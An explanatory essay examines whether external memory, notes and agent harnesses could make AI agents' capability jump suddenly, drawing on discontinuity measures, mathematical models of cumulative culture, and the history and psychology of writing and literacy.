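# Whether external memory and scaffolding produce discontinuous jumps in AI agent capability

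## The question, the parts of an AI agent, and what counts as a jump

An AI agent is an AI model that acts, receives the result and acts again until a task ends. Much of what an agent can do depends on two things outside the model. One is external memory, such as the notes it keeps between sessions and the documents it can search. The other is the software that connects it to tools, called a scaffold or harness. Developers can improve both without training a new model. Could such improvements make agents much more capable all at once?

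The case for expecting such a jump starts from human history. People's brains have changed little since writing appeared about five thousand years ago, yet in that time people have gone from bronze tools to antibiotics and spaceflight. Big Think, a popular science outlet, goes back further, saying that the intelligence later revolutions required had already evolved some 60,000 years ago. If brains stayed roughly constant, something else drove the progress, and the obvious candidate is the stock of knowledge outside any single person's head. In this argument, a present-day model resembles the early human brain. It has great general ability, but by default it retains nothing it worked out in earlier sessions. With a lasting record that it can search, correct and extend, it might make similar progress, possibly far faster, since software can copy a finding instantly. Some forecasts about continual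 learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model goes into use, rest on similar reasoning.

The premise that human brains stayed constant is only approximately true. Scientific American quotes the evolutionary biologist Kevin Laland, who points to hundreds of changes in the human genome over tens of thousands of years and finds it implausible that none of them altered how the brain works. The argument still holds, because it needs only that brains changed far less than human powers did. A bigger gap is that it doesn't establish how suddenly those powers grew. They grew enormously, but over millennia and with many causes besides writing, and constant brains are compatible with either gradual growth or leaps. Anyone who predicts a sudden rise in the capability of AI agents therefore needs separate evidence that it will be sudden.

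### One task through the loop

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model takes in text and produces more text, and software called the harness does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model retains nothing between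 calls, so all continuity comes from the growing text that the harness resends each time.

That text cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill that window.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, follows a small research agent past this limit. The agent has a folder of eight review documents, each about 41,000 tokens long, on species that biologists use to study ageing. In the first session, the user asks it to compare four of them. The agent looks in a directory named "memories", finds it empty, searches the folder and opens the reviews of the nematode worm, the mouse, the killifish and yeast. Its context grows from about 3,300 tokens to about 168,000. It then uses a memory tool to write a file of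 roughly 3,000 tokens on how long the four species live, how easily biologists can alter their genes and how well the findings apply to people. The context disappears when the session ends.

In the second session, the task is to compare all eight species, and the context window starts empty. The agent lists the directory, opens its old note, reads only the four reviews that the note does not cover, and adds them to the note. The model's weights are the same in both sessions.

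That file is about the simplest form of external memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines the term as any store of knowledge, information or past experience outside the model's parameters (its weights) or its state. Larger stores are usually vector databases, which represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and return the passages closest to a query. Fetching stored text by any method is called retrieval, and it can fail even when the right record exists. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why something crashed. The useful record is the crash log from two sessions ago, but a similarity search may instead return the sentence that most resembles the question.

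Compaction deals with a different problem, running out of room in the context window partway through a job. Once the text passes a set length, the model summarizes the work so far and the agent continues from the summary alone. According to He, the goals, decisions and main findings usually survive, but exact figures often do not. Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In Du's example, an agent is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. That instruction may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. A file would preserve the exact wording if the agent wrote the instruction down and later read the file.

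Du also writes the whole cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, the agent chooses its action $a_t$ at step $t$ based on its current input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$, and whatever the reading function $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. In the second equation, the function $U$ updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward $r_t$. The weights have no time index because they stay fixed while the memory changes, so anything this agent learns on the job has to pass through $M$. What the agent writes shapes its later actions, which shape what it writes next. The benefits of good notes could therefore compound, but one bad entry can also mislead the agent for many steps.

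### Memory, skills, protocols and the harness

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of things that developers have moved out of the model: memory, skills and protocols. The harness is the running environment that hosts all three. Memory covers what has happened and what the agent has found out. A skill is a reusable procedure for a class of tasks, typically in a plain text file named SKILL.md that gives the steps, when they apply and some examples. To save room, the harness may at first show the model only the skill's name and a short description, and load the full text when it is relevant to the task. Protocols are shared formats for requests between agents, tools and other software. With the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer can build a tool once and offer it to any agent that supports the format. In Bolin's example, Codex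 lists a weather-forecast tool from an MCP server alongside its built-in tools.

Zhou and colleagues compare external memory to writing, and they take their explanation of why such aids work from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising items on a page, without enlarging anyone's memory. Retrieval does the same for a model, which only has to use a fact supplied in its context instead of already knowing it. On this account, a memory system can help a great deal when the obstacle is forgetting, but much less when the model could not have used the fact anyway.

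*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) draws a related distinction between how well an agent performs as a system and how competent its model is. An agent can accumulate useful notes and perform better while the model's own competence, measured without the notes, stays the same. The distinction is correct, and it is a good reason not to describe note-taking as training, but it doesn't settle whether agents could leap ahead. A physicist without books, paper or instruments would also lose most of her ability to work, and the historical argument was about people together with their records. For that argument, the relevant capability is that of the whole agent, with the model's weights held fixed.

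### Measuring a discontinuity

All recorded progress comes in steps, one ship or one model at a time, so it helps to ask how large a step is compared with the trend before it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, built a measure for this purpose. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the years that actually passed:

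$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier rate per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a test score has been rising 5 points a year and then gains 50 points at once. The gain equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The size of the jump is that figure minus the time since the last reading, so if the last reading was a year old, the jump is nine years. Subtracting the elapsed time avoids counting it as a jump when a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once.

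AI Impacts calls a step of ten to a hundred years moderate and a step of more than a hundred years large. It calls a step robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from the earlier trend rather than noise in poor data.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the measure to 38 technological trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of these jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so these shares are loose upper bounds on what a fair sample would show.

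The survey found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in single product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. A narrow benchmark for agents may be more like a single feature, and their overall usefulness at work more like how well a product does its main job. If so, a jump on one benchmark would be weak evidence of a general jump. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, though two is a small sample.

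The measure also depends heavily on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. The choice of curve is especially important for fast-growing quantities. If a score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then reaches 64 the next year, the last step is a jump of 23 years relative to a straight line through the earlier points, but only two years relative to yearly doubling. The ten-year threshold in the AI Impacts test is also very high for AI agents, which have existed in their present form for only a few years. A jump of two or three years would fail the test but could still matter a great deal.

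### Three things called a jump

People who argue about sudden progress often have different events in mind. The made-up scores below all rise by 5 points a year until something happens in year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10 | 15 | 20 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Rate change | 10 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Threshold effect: underlying ability | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
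| Threshold effect: measured result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A level jump is a one-time rise. Here the score gains 55 points in one year, a ten-year discontinuity, and then returns to its old pace. In a rate change, the pace rises permanently, here from 5 points a year to 15. The first faster year counts as a discontinuity of only two years, so a search for big steps would miss it. The second series still catches up with the first in year 8, at 95, and stays ahead after that.

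Only later readings can distinguish a discontinuity from a faster trend, so AI Impacts waits for a third point before it treats a faster trend as established. The two often occur together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found relatively sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead of its trend, and the yearly gain in the record temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin around that time. The printing press mainly brought a change of pace, as the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

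In a threshold effect, the underlying ability improves steadily, but the measured result jumps when that ability passes a cutoff. The bottom two rows of the table describe one steadily improving system and a test that gives 100 to any ability of 25 or more and 0 to anything less. The measured result's earlier rate of improvement is zero, so the AI Impacts formula cannot give the jump a size. Grace's best example is the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, which beat the speed trend for crossing the ocean by about 350 years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for over a decade, but their speed did not count towards the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping.

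Thresholds can be more gradual than this. If a job has 100 steps and every one must go right, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

To recognise a threshold effect, one has to measure the underlying quantity, such as the range of the aircraft or the share of steps that an agent completes before it fails. If that quantity rose smoothly through the apparent jump, someone tracking it could have predicted the jump. A more direct test for external memory is to run the same weights on the same tasks, with and without the memory, for a long time. An early gain that then stays the same size would be a level jump. If the gap kept widening as the notes built up, with no new model, that would be a rate change, which would be much closer to what writing is supposed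 to have done for people.

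## Mathematical models of how culture accumulates

Researchers who study cultural evolution have equations that bear on whether better records would give a society a one-time jump in knowledge or a lasting change in how fast its knowledge grows. The equations describe cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations because learners keep and improve what they inherit. None of the equations below has a term for writing, but they do have terms for transmission fidelity, the share of a piece of knowledge that survives when one holder passes it to the next. Writing should raise that share, and so should an agent's memory file. One can therefore raise fidelity in the equations, leave the learners' brains unchanged, and work out how the growth of knowledge changes.

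### Copying the best person in the group

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) tried to explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. Henrich concluded that the Tasmanians had lost several valuable skills during their isolation. He assumed their brains were no different from anyone else's, and looked for the cause in how many people they could learn from.

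In Henrich's model, $N$ people all practise one skill, such as making nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. The skill is hard to copy, so learners usually do worse than the teacher, and the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount $\alpha$. Results also vary, with a spread $\beta$, so a learner occasionally beats the teacher through luck or a good guess. Henrich gave these results a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail.

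The best of the $N$ people is, on average, $\beta \ln N$ more skilled than the group's mean, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The average copy is worse than the best person's skill by $\alpha - 0.577\beta$. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant. It appears because the average of a lopsided curve lies a little above its most common value.) The change in the group's average skill over one generation, $\Delta\bar z$, is the first quantity minus the second:

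$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Average skill rises if $N$ is greater than a critical number of learners, $N^*$, and falls if it is smaller:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

Henrich hoped that archaeologists would eventually estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real tools by experiment. The next table uses made-up values to show a group of 300 learners, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, before and after better storage cuts the copying loss by a quarter.

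| | Before: α/β = 7 | After: α/β = 5.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given learner beats the teacher | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 190 |
| Critical number of learners | about 615 | about 107 |
| Change in average skill per generation | −0.72 | +1.03 |
| Average skill after 10 generations, starting from 100 | 92.8 | 110.3 |

The group starts gaining skill instead of losing it. To get the same effect without better storage, it would have to grow almost sixfold, because the number of learners affects the result only through its logarithm. The new storage changes the rate at which skill grows, but average skill is still 100 when it arrives, so a graph of skill would show a bend rather than a step. Crossing the critical number also makes little immediate difference. A group just below it loses skill very slowly and a group just above it gains skill very slowly, so it could take many generations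 to tell them apart.

Hard skills have a higher ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ than easy ones, so after the same fall in population, easy skills can keep improving while hard ones decline. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners. Under the formula, that is enough to sustain a skill with a ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 8, which needs about 1,670. He found this pattern in the archaeological record, where stone tools slowly improved while bone tools became rarer and then vanished about 3,500 years ago.

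If external memory made copying perfect, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would both be zero, and so would $\Delta\bar z$. Skill would neither fall nor rise, because copying errors and individual experiments are the model's only source of new ideas. The table assumes that better storage reduces the loss but does not change the variation. If it halved both, the critical number would stay at about 615, and the group of 300 would still lose skill, but half as fast.

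### How long knowledge lasts

A second family of models ignores how good people are at any one thing and counts how many pieces of knowledge a society holds. Magnus Enquist and colleagues developed several of them. The simplest version is one equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \gamma + \delta x - \lambda x$$

Here $x$ is the number of cultural elements, such as tools, recipes or techniques, and $t$ is time in generations. People invent $\gamma$ elements per generation from scratch. Each existing element also leads to new ones at a rate $\delta$, since a society with rope and wheels can invent pulleys. The last term accounts for loss, as each element has a chance $\lambda$ of disappearing in a generation.

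If $\lambda$ is larger than $\delta$, the stock levels off at $\gamma/(\lambda-\delta)$, where losses equal inventions. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\delta$, the stock grows exponentially in the long run, at a rate of $\delta-\lambda$.

Fidelity determines the loss rate $\lambda$. An element that survives each generation with a probability of 0.90 has a 0.10 chance of loss and lasts 10 generations on average. The average lifespan is 1 divided by (1 − fidelity), so the last few percentage points of fidelity matter far more than the earlier ones. The next table combines this arithmetic with the equation, using made-up invention rates of $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$. In every row the society starts with 12.5 elements, the level at which it would settle with a fidelity of 0.90.

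| Fidelity | Mean lifetime of an element | Elements after 10 generations | Elements after 100 generations | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 generations | 12.5 | 12.5 | none |
| 0.99 | 100 generations | 24 | 206 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 generations | 26 | 383 | 1.9% |

The society moves from stagnation to exponential growth between the first row and the second, since the threshold for these invention rates is a fidelity of 0.98. The next improvement also makes knowledge last ten times longer, but after ten generations it has added only two elements. Once people forget little, the rate of invention limits growth. Even perfect storage could not raise long-run growth above $\delta$, which is 2% here.

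Enquist's group had argued in words that longer-lived knowledge would give people more chances to refine and combine it. Lewis and Laland (2012) tested that argument with a simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Each simulated society begins with two of ten possible basic traits. Then one of four events occurs: someone invents another basic trait, combines two existing traits, or modifies a trait, or the society loses one. Useful traits are less likely to be lost than useless ones. The program repeats this 5,000 times. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four events, using the loss rate as a stand-in for transmission fidelity.

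Loss mattered most, and small reductions in it were enough to start cumulative culture. Modification and combination had less influence, and invention from scratch seemed unimportant. Of these three creative processes, combination contributed most to progress.

Some of this follows from the design. In the main runs the four probabilities add up to 1, so a lower loss rate automatically means more creative events, and any loss rate above one half means more losses than gains. Lewis and Laland also ran a smaller set of simulations in which the rates varied independently, and the results broadly agreed. But they never set any of the creative rates to zero, so they showed only that more invention from scratch made little difference in societies that already had some. They didn't test whether a society could accumulate knowledge by storage alone.

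Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, argue that preserving knowledge should matter more than refining it, because the more a society knows, the more it has to rediscover when transmission fails. They add that models often contain a minimum fidelity below which culture does not accumulate, though this threshold varies a great deal with the assumptions. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which let brain size and learning habits evolve together, the threshold was about 0.85 if the population already relied on learning from others and close to 1 if most individuals started out learning alone. Those simulations model how a species comes to depend on culture, so neither figure is a target for memory system designers. But the difference between them suggests that the same gain in fidelity can have a much larger effect in one population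 than in another.

### Bursts and collapses

The curves so far have all been smooth, but the archaeological record often shows long periods of little change that end when many tools suddenly appear or disappear. Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman (2015) built a model that can produce both smooth and sudden change, in which inventions depend on one another. A rare major invention opens up a set of related ones, as the first boat makes it worthwhile to invent paddles and anchors. People find the related inventions fairly quickly, and they can also combine tools from different sets.

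Suppose, again only for illustration, that a major invention occurs once in 50 generations on average, and that each one opens up 20 smaller inventions that people find over the next five generations. The long-run average is then about 0.4 inventions per generation. But in the five generations after a major invention, people make four per generation, almost ten times the average, and then invent very little until the next major one. Someone who saw only the burst could easily mistake it for a permanent increase in the rate of invention.

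Losses can also come in bursts. A change in the environment can make many tools useless at once, or a small group can die out when its members are the only people who know a whole set of techniques. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* is about the second danger. When people specialise, their toolkits overlap less, so the population can hold more kinds of tools. But fewer people know how to make each kind, so the population is more vulnerable to losing them.

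Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman later added contact between populations in *Greater than the sum of its parts*. Separate groups build up their own tools, and migrants bring these together in combinations that neither group had. Some of the combinations also let the land support more people, which raises the number of tools further. The number of tools rises as a polynomial of population size, so a small change in population has a disproportionate effect. If the relation were a simple square, 10% more people would mean 21% more tools. In Henrich's model, 10% more learners add only about $0.1\beta$ to each generation's change in skill.

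A population's knowledge can collapse suddenly even if nothing in its surroundings changes. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which everyone invents at the same constant rate, each learner acquires everything that a randomly chosen person knows, and knowledge is lost only when people die. The population's knowledge repeatedly grew steadily and then, at random moments, fell almost to nothing. Accumulated knowledge can last a very long time in this model, but eventually everyone who still has it may die before anyone learns from them. A copy stored outside people's heads would remove that particular risk.

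*Epistasis between cultural traits drives paradigm shifts in cultural evolution* (Pascual, Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) models another kind of sudden change. Each person has six yes-or-no traits, such as habits and beliefs, and tends to imitate others when doing so makes the whole set more consistent. When the environment changed very slowly and the traits were independent, the population moved smoothly from one set to another. When each trait affected just one other, the population could keep its old set for a long time and then switch abruptly. In one run, five of the six traits flipped together. Undoing the environmental change did not bring the old culture back. This is a threshold effect, but it changes which culture people have, not how much they can do. It would apply to capability only if several skills were of little use until people had all of them.

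### Growth without a ceiling

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, asked when technology can go on becoming more complex indefinitely. In their model a society consists of two strings of ones and zeros. One string represents its technologies and the other its needs, problems and goals. The length of a string stands for complexity. Effectiveness, $E$, is the degree to which the strings match, from 0 to 1. The society's resources, $R$, are

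$$R = C_S E - C_T (1-E)$$

where $C_S$ is the length of the problem string and $C_T$ the length of the technology string. The first term is the benefit of solving problems, and the second is the cost of keeping up technologies that don't help. If both strings have length 10 and $E$ is 0.9, the society earns 8 units. At length 100 and the same effectiveness it earns 80. If $E$ is only 0.5, it earns nothing at either length.

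Each unit allows one attempt to change one of the two strings by deleting, flipping or adding a digit. The society always adopts a change that improves the match, and sometimes adopts one that doesn't. Each string has its own strictness setting. At a strictness of 0.95, for instance, the society accepts 5% of the changes that bring no improvement.

In about 98% of runs, the society ran out of resources. Even with the most successful combination, a strictness of 0.95 for technologies and 0.80 for problems, only about 11% of societies lasted the full 10,000 generations. Societies that were almost perfectly strict about both survived longest on average, but most of them stayed very simple, with strings about 11 digits long. Their technologies fitted their few problems so well that hardly any change looked like an improvement. A few societies passed a critical point, after which complexity kept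 rising, in some cases faster and faster.

This transition occurs because the model assumes that more resources allow more search and sets no limit on resources. A more complex society can obtain more resources, so it can try more changes and finds more of the expansions that increase its resources again. Winters and Charbonneau list the linear relation between complexity and potential resources among their simplifications. If each extra digit added less to potential resources than the one before, the acceleration might fade.

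The strings pass from one generation to the next without copying errors, so every society in the model has something close to a perfect record. Nearly all of them still fail, many because they let too many bad changes into the record. Winters and Charbonneau suggest that a writing system could be one reason some societies command more resources than others, but they did not model this.

### The dispute over population size

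Most attempts to test these ideas on real societies have focused on the number of learners. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) challenges both Henrich's assumptions and the evidence for his conclusion.

Vaesen and colleagues doubted that people in small societies look for the best practitioner and copy that person. Many ethnographic studies find that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or copied whatever was most common, skill no longer depended on population size. When learners copied people at random, skill depended on population size only for some population sizes. Vaesen and colleagues also objected that people who lose their best craftsmen can practise more, trade more or accept a smaller catch instead of falling back on simpler tools.

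On Tasmania, they argued that bone points are the only artefact that the islanders are known to have given up, and those were easy to make. One broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder. (Henrich had described the canoes as crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled along. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy.)

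Finally, they counted eight studies that had compared population size with at least one rival explanation for how complex a society's tools were. Two found the predicted link with population size, one of them in ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. The other six did not, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had worked on studies with both results. His 2013 paper with Ruttle and colleagues, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups.

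Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. On the evidence, they mainly argued that $N$ is the number of people who share information, not the number in a census. A small band that regularly meets its neighbours may have a large $N$, and most of the negative studies used census figures for well-connected groups. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. They said that little in the theory depended on the Tasmanian case and left its details to a separate paper.

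The distinction between the census population and the number of people who share information is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test because hardly anyone has measured the second number. It could be above or below the census figure. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, the effective number can fall substantially when many people learn from one person.

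On learning from parents, Henrich and colleagues pointed out that the original paper had already covered it. If learners copy the best person only a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Change is slower, but the critical number of learners is the same unless $p$ is zero. But this reply works only if children who copy their parents lose nothing on average, while those who copy the best person lose as much as before. If both kinds of copying are equally lossy and $p$ is one half, the critical number in the earlier example rises from about 615 to roughly 380,000. Henrich's threshold is therefore very sensitive to how often people can find and copy the best available source.

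The critics have shown that population size, at least as researchers have measured it so far, is a poor general explanation of the archaeological record. Their work doesn't rule out a role for fidelity, which is the part of the theory that bears on external memory and has more favourable evidence. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which chains of volunteers made things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets, and each person passed something on to the next. Improvements were more likely to build up when people could teach or use language. Because the chains were short and the objects simple, the experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size over centuries.

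### If storage suddenly improves

In these models, better storage only reduces losses, so a society that gets it can't gain more in a generation than it invents. The society in the retention example invents 1.25 elements per generation, just enough to replace the ones it forgets. If it suddenly stopped forgetting, its rate of accumulation would jump from zero to 1.25 elements per generation, but its stock would grow by only a tenth in the first generation.

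The equations produce a level jump only if one adds to them a stock of useful knowledge that already exists but that nobody can reach. People who learned to read the books in an abandoned library would add their contents to $x$ almost at once. An agent that gained access to years of unread project records might do the same. The size of the jump would depend on how much of that material was new to the agent and still useful, and the jump would end when the backlog ran out.

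The models measure time in generations, so how sudden a change looks in calendar time depends on how long a generation lasts. For humans, 100 generations take about 2,500 years. If a generation is instead a one-hour agent session followed by a handoff to the next agent, 100 generations take about four days. A gradual change over many handoffs could then look like a sudden jump on a chart with one point per year. However, an hour's session may also produce far fewer new ideas than a human lifetime, in which case $\gamma$ and $\delta$ would be much smaller too. Among humans, the effect of writing would have looked more gradual, because writing took millennia to reach most people.

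Better storage alone can produce some of the predicted gains. Knowledge lasts longer, and the random collapses in the model by Wakano and colleagues become less likely. If all invention is from scratch and happens at a steady rate, better storage also gradually raises the level at which the stock of knowledge settles. For exponential growth, existing knowledge must also lead to new knowledge faster than people lose what they have. Bursts depend on rare major inventions, which storage can keep available for later combinations but can't produce.

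Henrich's model requires learners who vary and who can tell which result is best. A lone agent that reads only its predecessor's notes has an $N$ of 1, so there is nothing to choose between. It makes progress only if the average successor improves on what it inherits. A thousand agents that share one archive and can test its contents are in a much better position, provided they don't all try the same thing. Researchers can measure how much of a note is lost at each handoff between agents, which corresponds to $\lambda$. To find out whether growth would continue, they would also need to estimate $\delta$ by checking whether agents with fuller archives make discoveries faster.

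## What writing and notation did for people

Human history is the main reason for expecting external memory to produce a leap, but judging by the dates, the change in humans was slow. People built up knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote, and writing then took about five thousand years to reach most of the world's adults.

### Before and after the first tablets

Stone tools are the best early evidence, because they survive and archaeologists can work out how people made them. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that the Oldowan, a simple kind of flaked tool, appeared between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. A common test of cumulative culture, quoted in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, is that no individual could have invented the behaviour alone. Oldowan tools fail this test, because one person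 could probably have reinvented them from scratch.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps in toolmaking sequences of different ages to find when toolmaking became cumulative. They compared these counts with those for tools made by other primates, by inexperienced human toolmakers and by random flaking, none of which took more than about six steps. The ancient sequences stayed within or close to that range until roughly 600,000 years ago, after which some had as many as 18 steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in a similar period, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then people were fixing stone points to wooden shafts, which is very hard to learn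 just by watching.

A count of steps can show when toolmakers must have been learning from one another, but not why the count rose. Brains were still getting bigger at the time, so culture wasn't improving while the brain stayed the same. The count does show that knowledge began to accumulate without written records, so writing can at most have changed the pace of a very old process.

The history of writing itself has long gaps between one step and the next. All the early dates here are approximate.

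| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 8000 BC | Farmers in the Near East begin using small clay tokens, probably to keep count of goods |
| 3500 BC | Administrators seal tokens inside clay envelopes and press marks into the outside |
| 3300 BC | Scribes at Uruk, in what is now Iraq, keep accounts on clay tablets |
| 2600 BC | Mesopotamian scribes write down literature as well as accounts and lists |
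| 800 BC | Greeks adapt the Phoenician alphabet and add vowels |
| AD 1040 | Bi Sheng makes movable type in China |
| AD 1450 | Johannes Gutenberg prints with movable metal type in Germany |
| AD 1820 | About one adult in eight worldwide can read |
| 20th century | Readers become a majority of the world's adults |

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat interpreted the tokens as counters, though some of her colleagues dispute parts of her interpretation. If she is right, people kept accounts for more than 4,000 years before they had writing, and then wrote for about 700 years before producing literature. Gutenberg came almost 5,000 years after the first tablets, and Grace found that even print mainly changed the pace.

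Writing spread slowly, which could hide a sudden effect on each user. A temple office that started keeping tablets may have become much better at tracking its grain within a year, while the population average hardly moved because few people could read. Detecting such an effect requires looking at individual readers.

### Did literacy change how people think?

In his influential *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, the psychologist Merlin Donald argued that humans have gone through three major cognitive transitions in the past two million years, each of which gave them a new way of representing the world. They acquired first mimetic skill, the ability to act things out deliberately, then language, and finally external symbols such as pictures and writing. The brain stores the first two, but the third relies on technology. Donald called these external records exograms, to distinguish them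 from memory traces in the brain. Exograms can last for centuries, and people can lay them side by side, rearrange them and add more without running out of room.

In *Origins of the Modern Mind*, Donald supports his case for a third transition partly by citing "the rapid emergence of whole new classes of memory representations". The emergence was rapid relative to biological evolution, since his third transition starts with the images of the last Ice Age, tens of thousands of years before the first tablets. The account explains well why records might matter, but the archaeological sequence cannot show how much of the later change records caused, because so much else was changing too.

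Jack Goody, an anthropologist, and Ian Watt, a literary historian, argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) that societies without writing revise their past to fit the present without noticing. One of their examples is the Gonja state in what is now northern Ghana. When British officials wrote down its founding story around 1900, the story gave the founder seven sons, one for each division of the state. Sixty years later, two divisions had disappeared and the story gave him five sons. The written version still lists all seven, so readers can see the contradiction and ask which account is true. Goody and Watt thought that once the alphabet had made reading fairly easy, this habit of comparing texts helped the Greeks develop formal logic and critical history.

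Psychologists then looked for similar effects in living people. Patricia Greenfield compared schooled and unschooled Wolof children in Senegal. The schoolchildren were more likely to sort the same objects in several ways and found it easier to explain their groupings. Greenfield and Jerome Bruner concluded that written language promotes abstract thought. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, objected that the schoolchildren had also spent years in lessons. No study in this line of work had tested literacy separately from schooling.

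Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to do that among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with a sign for each syllable. Between 20 and 25% of Vai men could read it, and they learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. They used it for letters, business ledgers and lists of who had given what at a funeral. The fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), and Scribner and Cole published the full account in 1981 in the book *The Psychology of Literacy*.

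The researchers first gave more than 700 Vai adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning problems like those in the earlier studies. People who had been to school did better, especially those who had attended longer, but men who could read only the Vai script did no better than men who could not read. The researchers then tested whether readers were better at analysing language, for example at defining words or saying what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. The readers had a small advantage on some of these tasks and none on others.

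Scribner and Cole then changed their approach, watching what people did with the script and designing tasks that drew on the same skills. Letter writers have to make themselves clear to someone who isn't there, so the researchers taught people a simple racing game and asked them to explain it to a listener who had never seen it. Reading the Vai script also involves holding a string of syllables in mind until they form words, because writers leave no spaces and don't mark tone. To test this skill, they had people listen to slow recordings of sentences and repeat them.

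| Task | Did readers of the Vai script do better than non-readers? |
|---|---|
| Sorting and verbal reasoning | No |
| Saying what is wrong with a spoken sentence | Slightly |
| Explaining the board game, in person or in a dictated letter | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Repeating sentences broken into words | No |
| Repeating sentences broken into syllables | Yes, but only advanced readers |

The effects of literacy were narrow and closely tied to what people used it for. Scribner and Cole also found that some non-readers scored high on every task.

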